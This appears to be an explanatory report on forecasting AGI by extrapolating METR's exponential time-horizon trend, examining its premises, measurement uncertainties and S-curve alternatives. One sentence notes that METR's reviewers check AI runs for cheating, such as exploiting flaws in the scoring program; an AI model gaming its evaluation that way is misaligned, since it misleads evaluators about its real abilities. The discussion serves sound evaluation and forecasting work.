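# Extrapolating exponential AI progress to AGI: the dispute and the views of AI success behind it

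## The argument from exponential progress to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ, and so do estimates of when AGI will arrive. Extrapolation is a popular way to make these estimates. A forecaster fits a trend to a measure of AI performance that has grown exponentially, then extends it to a level that seems to amount to AGI.

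Most readers encounter the argument as a chart that plots the performance of AI models, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates. The models fall close to a straight line, and extending that line reaches human-level work within a few years. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, extends the line from tasks of about 12 hours to tasks a week long in 2028, a month long in 2029 and a year long in 2031. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits exponential curves to several AI measures and projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable by 2030 than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of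 2023.

### Exponential growth and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. Suppose that an AI can handle one-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every six months. The length reaches two hours after six months, four after a year, 16 after two years, 64 after three and 1,024 after five. On an ordinary scale that fits all these values, the first three years look almost flat and the curve seems to shoot up at the end. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as high as the step from 512 to 1,024. The same numbers therefore form a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

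A quantity that starts at Q₀ and doubles every d months reaches Q₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months, so it takes d × log₂(T/Q₀) months to reach a target T. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the target, setting the target ten times too low makes the forecast too early by only about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months in the example. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, since halving d halves the whole wait.

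The explainer's dates show both effects. They fit a starting task length of 12 hours, a doubling time of seven months and a week of 168 clock hours. Counting a week as about 40 working hours, which is arguably better for a measure of working time, brings each date forward by a little over a year. The choice of doubling time matters more. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives roughly seven months for the period since 2019 but three to four months for the period since 2024. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the wait for year-long tasks falls from about five and a half years to under three.

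### How developers make a current model

The models on these charts are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, for how that error falls as computing, data and model size grow. The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a programming exercise or a mathematics problem, a program tests the result, and training makes the steps behind a correct answer more likely. This method has driven much of the recent gain in code and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but developers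 find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can also use extra computing while the model answers, by having it write out long chains of intermediate steps or produce several attempts and select one. "Reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 combine reinforcement learning with this extra computing, and foxphilip links the faster growth since 2024 to their arrival. A single line on the chart can therefore join models built in rather different ways.

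### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a lower standard: a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems against it. The score gives equal weight to ten abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

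A system could meet one of these definitions and not another. One with no lasting memory might outperform people at a great deal of paid work and still fall short of the well-educated adult, while one at the median human level on most tasks might do worse than any trained worker at that worker's own job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes eight families of definition, which include AI that can automate AI research and AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The wording can change a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for "high-level machine intelligence".

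Much stronger models have not settled the matter either. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack faculties that others treat as essential.

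### The four premises

To get from the points on the chart to a date for AGI, a forecaster needs four premises.

1. A measured quantity has grown exponentially.
2. The growth will continue, at least until the quantity reaches the level of interest.
3. The quantity tracks the ability that AGI requires.
4. Some value of the quantity marks AGI, or marks AI able to build AGI.

Premise 1 is a claim about the past, and it can fail if the data fit an exponential curve badly or fit some other curve just as well. It also matters which quantity the forecaster has chosen, because exponential growth in computing does not by itself imply exponential growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They add that this may produce linear growth in what AI can do, exponential growth,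 or anything in between.

Premise 2, that the growth will continue, is the riskiest part of the extrapolation. According to Sarma and colleagues, one of the method's main limits is that a fitted trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasts can be too high or too low. In January 2026, when a leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24. By early March, a newer model was already estimated at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was noisy, but Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

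Premise 3 is easy to miss because a forecaster can assume it just by labelling a chart's axis "capability". The figure of 5,000 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* is a ratio between the difficulties of the tasks that models complete with 80% success. Calling that ratio a gain in capability assumes that the tasks represent capability in general, and the paper concedes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. METR's original chart covers mostly software tasks, though its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds longer and more open-ended ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes this premise with data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. These tasks are far shorter than extrapolations from the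 benchmarks imply.

Premise 4 has a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, some value of the measured quantity corresponds to AGI itself. foxphilip suggests that once the time horizon reaches a year, a model might be able to do everything people can do in the field the tasks come from, since people may be able to split even very complex problems into year-long pieces. The restriction to one field is a large qualification if that field is software. In the indirect form, the value corresponds to the point at which AI can do most of the work of developing AI, and those systems then build AGI. This form needs only a weaker version of premise 3, because a measure of programming skill need not track the abilities of a diplomat or a teacher as long as it tracks the ability to do AI research. But the forecaster must also claim that automated research would close whatever gap remains.

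People who doubt one of the premises usually still think AGI is possible but change when they expect it. Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, holds that their strongest arguments are about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. A sceptic of this kind can accept that progress has been exponential so far and still expect AGI decades later than someone who extrapolates the trend.

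### Two views of what current success rests on

How plausible the premises look depends a good deal on how one explains the success of current models. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration reflects a new kind of progress or larger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. Two broad explanations of why current models work so well recur in the debate.

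On the general-ability view, current success reflects one broad ability that grows as developers scale up models and training. People write about everything, so a network that predicts the next word well has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this makes language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes much wider abilities possible. He considers even the first large language models general, though barely articulate. Supporters point to the range of things a single model can do, from medicine to mathematics, often without training for the particular task, and to scaling laws that have held over several orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues describe the resulting position as the view that AGI needs no fundamentally new paradigm, only the present one at sufficient scale, with incremental improvements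 along the way.

On the narrow-gains view, current success is a collection of skills that developers have built with computing, data and training aimed at particular kinds of task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of AI work on puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, contrasts doing "more with more" with doing "more with less". It argues that today's systems accumulate capabilities by adding resources, whereas intelligence lies in discovering compact principles from little evidence. The survey puts the best AI at 13% on the newest set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-6 Astra has since reached 62.7% under the standard test conditions and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning between requests. A high score alone does not answer the objection, however, which is about how much data and computing a system needs in order to learn. Joscha Bach,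 an early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint in Musser's article, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. The strong results in code and mathematics also fit this view, since automatic checking makes targeted training easiest in those fields. People who hold the view can still value these skills, since a large enough collection could take over a great deal of human work.

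The disagreement bears mainly on premises 2 and 3. Sarma and colleagues treat it as the central dispute in AGI forecasting and split it into nearly the same two questions, whether the current trajectory continues and whether it is "pointed at the right destination". If one general ability grows with scale, the trend should continue as long as developers can pay for more computing and find more data, and any demanding test, including one made up of software tasks, will track that ability fairly well. If the gains are narrow, growth depends on a supply of tasks that developers can check and train for. Progress may then stay fast in programming but stall in work that can't be checked quickly, and a software measure will track little beyond software.

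People on both sides largely accept Premise 1, that the data points have risen exponentially. Disagreement over Premise 4 does not follow the split between the two views. Someone who thinks the gains are narrow may still expect AGI soon by the indirect route, if they think targeted training can improve AI's ability to do AI research. Believing in a single general ability is also compatible with expecting a long wait, since money or chips may run out before the trend reaches AGI.

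## What the time-horizon trend measures

METR's chart is the usual evidence for premise 1, that some measure of AI performance has grown exponentially. Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate that combines AI runs with timings of human experts. The choices behind these estimates can easily move a point up or down by a factor of two, but most of those choices have much less effect on the slope of the line, which determines the doubling time.

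### From tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven, called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia counts as one minute, writing a script to convert data between formats as 56 minutes, and making a financial program 30 times faster with custom code for graphics chips as eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

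To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired and timed professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (272 of 558). Where METR has no usable timing, it relies on an estimate, usually an expert's.

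These professionals were new to each task. When METR had contractors make some repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes two hours for a capable outsider, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who knows the project might finish it much faster.

For the AI runs, METR connects a model to software that lets it issue commands, see the results and continue over many steps. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. How long the AI takes doesn't affect the result, though successful agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

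METR then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula in a research note from March:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h. METR finds the values of h and β separately for each model, choosing those that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

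Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than 60 minutes, which is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

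The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the same model would have an 80% horizon of 23 minutes. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because a single slope describes both easy and hard tasks. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limitations that a model that improves on tasks well above its horizon, and gets no worse at anything, can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the extra successes flatten the curve.

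Task length predicts difficulty only on average, so a 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

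METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against those dates. If the line rises by 1.7 doublings a year, the doubling time is 12 / 1.7, or about seven months. For models released up to March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data much better than either. S-curves are harder to rule out because their early part also looks exponential.

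### The doubling times

The first estimate of the doubling time, from 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, was about seven months. Kwa and colleagues checked it by leaving out the single-step tasks, and the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate. They also found an exponential trend, with a shorter doubling time, on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of software problems with estimated completion times.

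In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the long-run trend combines results from two sets of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for this update. The table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

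| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2019 | 195.8 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165.3 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2024 | 108.9 days | | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196.5 days | | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
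| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 88.6 days | | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 3.6 months | | 10 times |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both versions of the test, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration. But it looks larger with the new tasks, either because they overstate it or because the old ones understated it. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model of late 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. These lower early estimates and higher recent ones make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

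The November doubling time is about 110 days, between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. This suggests that the faster pace has continued rather than sped up again. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023.

Over two years, horizons grow about 13-fold at the long-run rate and about 100-fold at the November rate. The rate since 2024 describes current methods better, but it is based on fewer models and a shorter period than the long-run rate.

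### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again to each sample. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on the particular tasks in the collection.

On Time Horizon 1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had an estimated horizon of 3.5 minutes (interval 1.6 to 6.9). GPT-5's was 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes (170 to 729). Each upper limit is about twice the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the upper limit at more than five times the estimate.

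The interval is so wide because the test has too few long tasks for this model. Estimating a horizon requires both shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. The collection has plenty of both for a model with a one-hour horizon, but no task takes more than 30 hours, so few are above the level of a model with a 12-hour horizon. Some of the bootstrap's random draws contain hardly any long tasks that the model fails, and in those draws the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. This extends the interval mainly upwards, because the many shorter tasks still limit how low the horizon can be.

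METR is also least certain about the lengths of the long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five had measured human times. By May 2026, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update raise this limit, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks of about a work week. But Newsroom America describes the new tasks as estimated to take people far longer, so the work-week figure probably depends even more on estimates of task length.

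Near the ceiling, the choice of formula also starts to affect the estimated horizon. METR's March note recalculates Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real record. The 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. The 50% horizon falls because the real model sometimes failed at trivial tasks, and the logistic curve could fit those failures only by sloping gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

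The note also examines other reasonable choices. Fitting different curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) METR had also just corrected an error in its fit, a term that made the curves too shallow and inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Most of the alternatives give results within the published intervals, but this is only weak reassurance, since one interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices.

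### Errors in the human timings

METR's standard fit treats each task's length as exact, though people vary a lot in how long they take. The March note estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

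*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these errors affect the doubling time. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that many people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

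An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, would shift the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by about four months at the November rate, or by eight months at the long-run rate.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its longer, harder tasks to more skilled people, though this cannot be tested with the available data. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier ones, and true growth is faster than the chart shows.

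Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) finds a larger problem with the 80% horizons, which Moss thinks METR overstates by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative curves raise the 80% horizon instead, so the direction of the error is in dispute. This is a problem for forecasts that use an 80% threshold, but Moss's correction changes the timing by no more than about a year, again because it mostly shifts the level.

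### A flat stretch in the scale

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simpler of their two models is

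log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend to fit the data, as long as it never slopes downwards.

The result is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

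To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their models were more accurate than a refined version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs.

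Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and their finding probably matters little for the full trend, which runs from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026. It matters more for the doubling time since 2023. The trend since then starts with GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, inside the flat stretch, so its first few doublings may have been unusually easy to achieve. ErnestScribbler's result does not rule this out, because that analysis varied the human timings and not the relation between time and difficulty.

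### Whether the unit makes the growth exponential

A more general objection would apply even if every estimate were exact. Saying that *AI* is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability does. Ten more points on an exam may require a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on the questions. Chess-style ratings give the odds that one player beats another, but a model that beats its rival in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 isn't 999 times better at writing software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and the formula that combines the results determines the size of its intervals.

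Measures like these can usually rank models correctly. But many other scales would give the same ranking, and progress that looks exponential on one scale may be a straight line on another.

Measuring the horizon in hours doesn't remove the problem. Hours have a true zero and a constant size, but here they measure how long tasks take people. As problems get harder, the time people need tends to multiply instead of rising by a fixed amount. A pupil may do this year's exercises in minutes but need months to learn enough to do the exercises set three years later. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, an AI that improves in equal steps will have a horizon that keeps doubling. On this account, the trend is exponential because of how people's working time depends on difficulty, while the AI itself improves at a steady rate.

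Six of METR's estimates show how much the trend's shape depends on the scale. The table gives each horizon in minutes, as doublings above one minute, and as the chance of completing a typical four-hour task, calculated with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example.

| Model | Horizon in minutes | Doublings above one minute | Chance on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3% |
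| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 5.9 | 23% |
| o3 | 121 | 6.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 7.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 8.3 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 720 | 9.5 | 72% |

In minutes, the last step is by far the largest. Opus 4.6 added about 400 minutes to the previous record of 320, set by Opus 4.5, but hardly anyone thinks this one upgrade was a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined. In doublings, the same step is slightly larger than the one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3. The last column can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off however good the models become.

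The column of doublings has some independent support as a measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, as the α in their formula, without converting it into hours. After they adjusted the zero point and the size of the unit, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The straight line on the chart therefore fits steady growth in ability just as well as exponential growth in task length. The data can't show which of these is the right description of "capability", because they differ only in the choice of unit.

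The best reply is that human time is worth measuring whether or not it is proportional to intelligence. Employers pay for work by the hour, and it matters a great deal whether a model can finish an hour-long job or a week-long one by itself. A model with twice the horizon doesn't feel twice as good to use, but that doesn't count against the measure. The user may have to step in half as often, but has about twice as much unfamiliar code to read each time. This reply seems right, and it supports the claim that the length of the tasks AI can do has grown exponentially, at least for tasks like METR's. It doesn't justify calling the AI itself 5,000 times more capable.

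Even when the horizon is measured in hours, its growth rate depends on how it is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to find the longest tasks on which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Reliability falls with task length for both the AI and people, and the horizon is the point where the two curves cross. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the AI moves that point a long way, and once the AI is more reliable at every length, the horizon is infinite. The measure is relevant to when AI will match people on long tasks, but its growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly the models are improving.

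The lack of equal intervals need not change a forecast. Suppose the target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. From 12 hours, that is 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months at the November rate. A forecaster who prefers to plot ability can convert the target to that scale, extend the same trend and get the same date. But the conversion has to hold all the way to the target, and METR's older tasks stop at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue for longer tasks. Another range where difficulty barely rises with task length would let horizons grow quickly with little real improvement, while a range where it rises steeply could stall the trend even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

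## Exponential or S-curve: whether the trend can be expected to continue

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so premise 2 can only mean that the growth lasts long enough to reach AGI. The usual alternative is an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point where it stops getting steeper, and levels off at a ceiling. Both sides accept that AI progress will flatten eventually. They disagree about whether it will flatten before AGI, and about what a forecaster should assume when nobody knows.

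### What early data can show

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where y is half of L. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so y is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is an exponential. The percentage by which the S-curve falls below that exponential is equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For example, it is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10% of the ceiling.

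METR's estimates for leading models can easily be off by a factor of two, so nobody could see that an S-curve had fallen 10% below the exponential trend. An S-curve is that far below the trend when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and if its early doubling time is four months, it reaches its inflection point only about 13 months later. The height of the ceiling is just as hard to see, because a curve with a ceiling ten times as high and an inflection point 13 months later has practically the same early part. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves to its data partly because tiny differences in the early points can produce very different ceilings.

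Epidemiologists face the same problem, even though they know what causes the growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. Different parameter values fitted the data well but gave opposite forecasts. In 26% of the forecasts the lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak, and in 74% it only slowed the spread. The real peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown. Better records would not have solved the problem, because forecasts from artificial data without any errors also diverged widely. Even a visible bend in the curve was weak evidence that a peak was coming, since growth can slow for a while and then become exponential again at a lower rate.

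It is easier to detect that growth is slowing than to predict where it will stop. In Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the first 10 days of data fit both exponential and slower growth, but 20 to 30 days were enough to rule out exponential growth, before the peak on day 43, according to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

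The sign to look for in AI is therefore a lengthening doubling time, which METR's results up to November 2026 don't show. But they don't rule out a ceiling either. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the data, all about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028. Two accelerating curves reach it 8 to 10 months earlier, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches it. Adding METR's older models, as a commenter familiar with the data suggested, hardly changed the result.

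An extrapolation becomes speculative when it goes far beyond the data without explaining what causes the trend. METR's record runs from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 14 doublings. Extrapolating to a horizon of one working month is a modest step by comparison, since it takes less than four more doublings. Moss also gives dates for a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming and which is another 14 doublings beyond Opus 4.6. On the steady trend, the horizon would reach that level in July 2032, but this date depends almost entirely on the assumption that whatever has driven the growth will continue to do so.

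### The case that growth has already slowed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argue that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data for the 15 models that led the field when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

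They also offer an explanation. Until about 2023, on their account, models improved because developers scaled up data and model size, and then the cost of doing so became prohibitive. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept the overall trend going. They express this as

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

where h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning and the two constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The parts multiply because reasoning is worth more on top of a strong base model. Ge and colleagues assumed that b and r each follow an S-curve and fitted the formula to METR's record of passes and failures. The base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024. The reasoning curve was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026, four months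 after publication. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

Ge and colleagues assert in their abstract that the data do "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons", but they are more cautious in the rest of the paper. There they call continued exponential growth plausible, present the plateau as an alternative rather than a refutation, and say that the data alone can't rule out either.

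### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of k logistic S-curves that are equally steep and have evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all the curves grow exponentially, and the product's growth rate is the sum of theirs. As each curve levels off, it stops contributing, so the product's growth rate falls from k times that of a single curve to k − 1 times, then k − 2, and finally to zero.

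If three curves each double every 12 months in their early phase, their product at first doubles every four months. Once one curve has levelled off, the product doubles every six months, and with only one curve still growing, it doubles every 12. When the last curve levels off, growth stops. On a logarithmic chart, the product looks like a line that becomes less steep each time a curve levels off. If the data points are few and noisy, an observer could mistake much of that line for a straight one and get no warning of the plateau.

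The theorem doesn't fit AI well, however. It assumes identical curves, and growth is fastest at the beginning, whereas METR's doubling time has become shorter since 2023. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can produce a period of faster growth before a plateau, because its reasoning part, 1 + γ₂r, equals 1 until reasoning models appear. If γ₂ were 9, this part would then rise from 1 to 10, and a steep rise could more than offset the levelling off of the base curve.

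### How well the fit holds up

The inflection date of the single S-curve depends largely on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes. If that curve predicts a horizon of ten minutes for a model whose horizon is five, the squared error is 25. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes, adds about 260. The newest few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and even an error of a large factor on the older ones adds little to the total. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement over the inflection date.

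Whether a curve has an inflection point depends on the scale. A logistic curve has none on a logarithmic axis, where it flattens steadily. This is an instance of the problem with units that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises for every measure of AI capability. The doubling time is a better test, because a logistic curve's doubling time has grown to twice its early value by the inflection point, whereas METR's doubling time had shortened.

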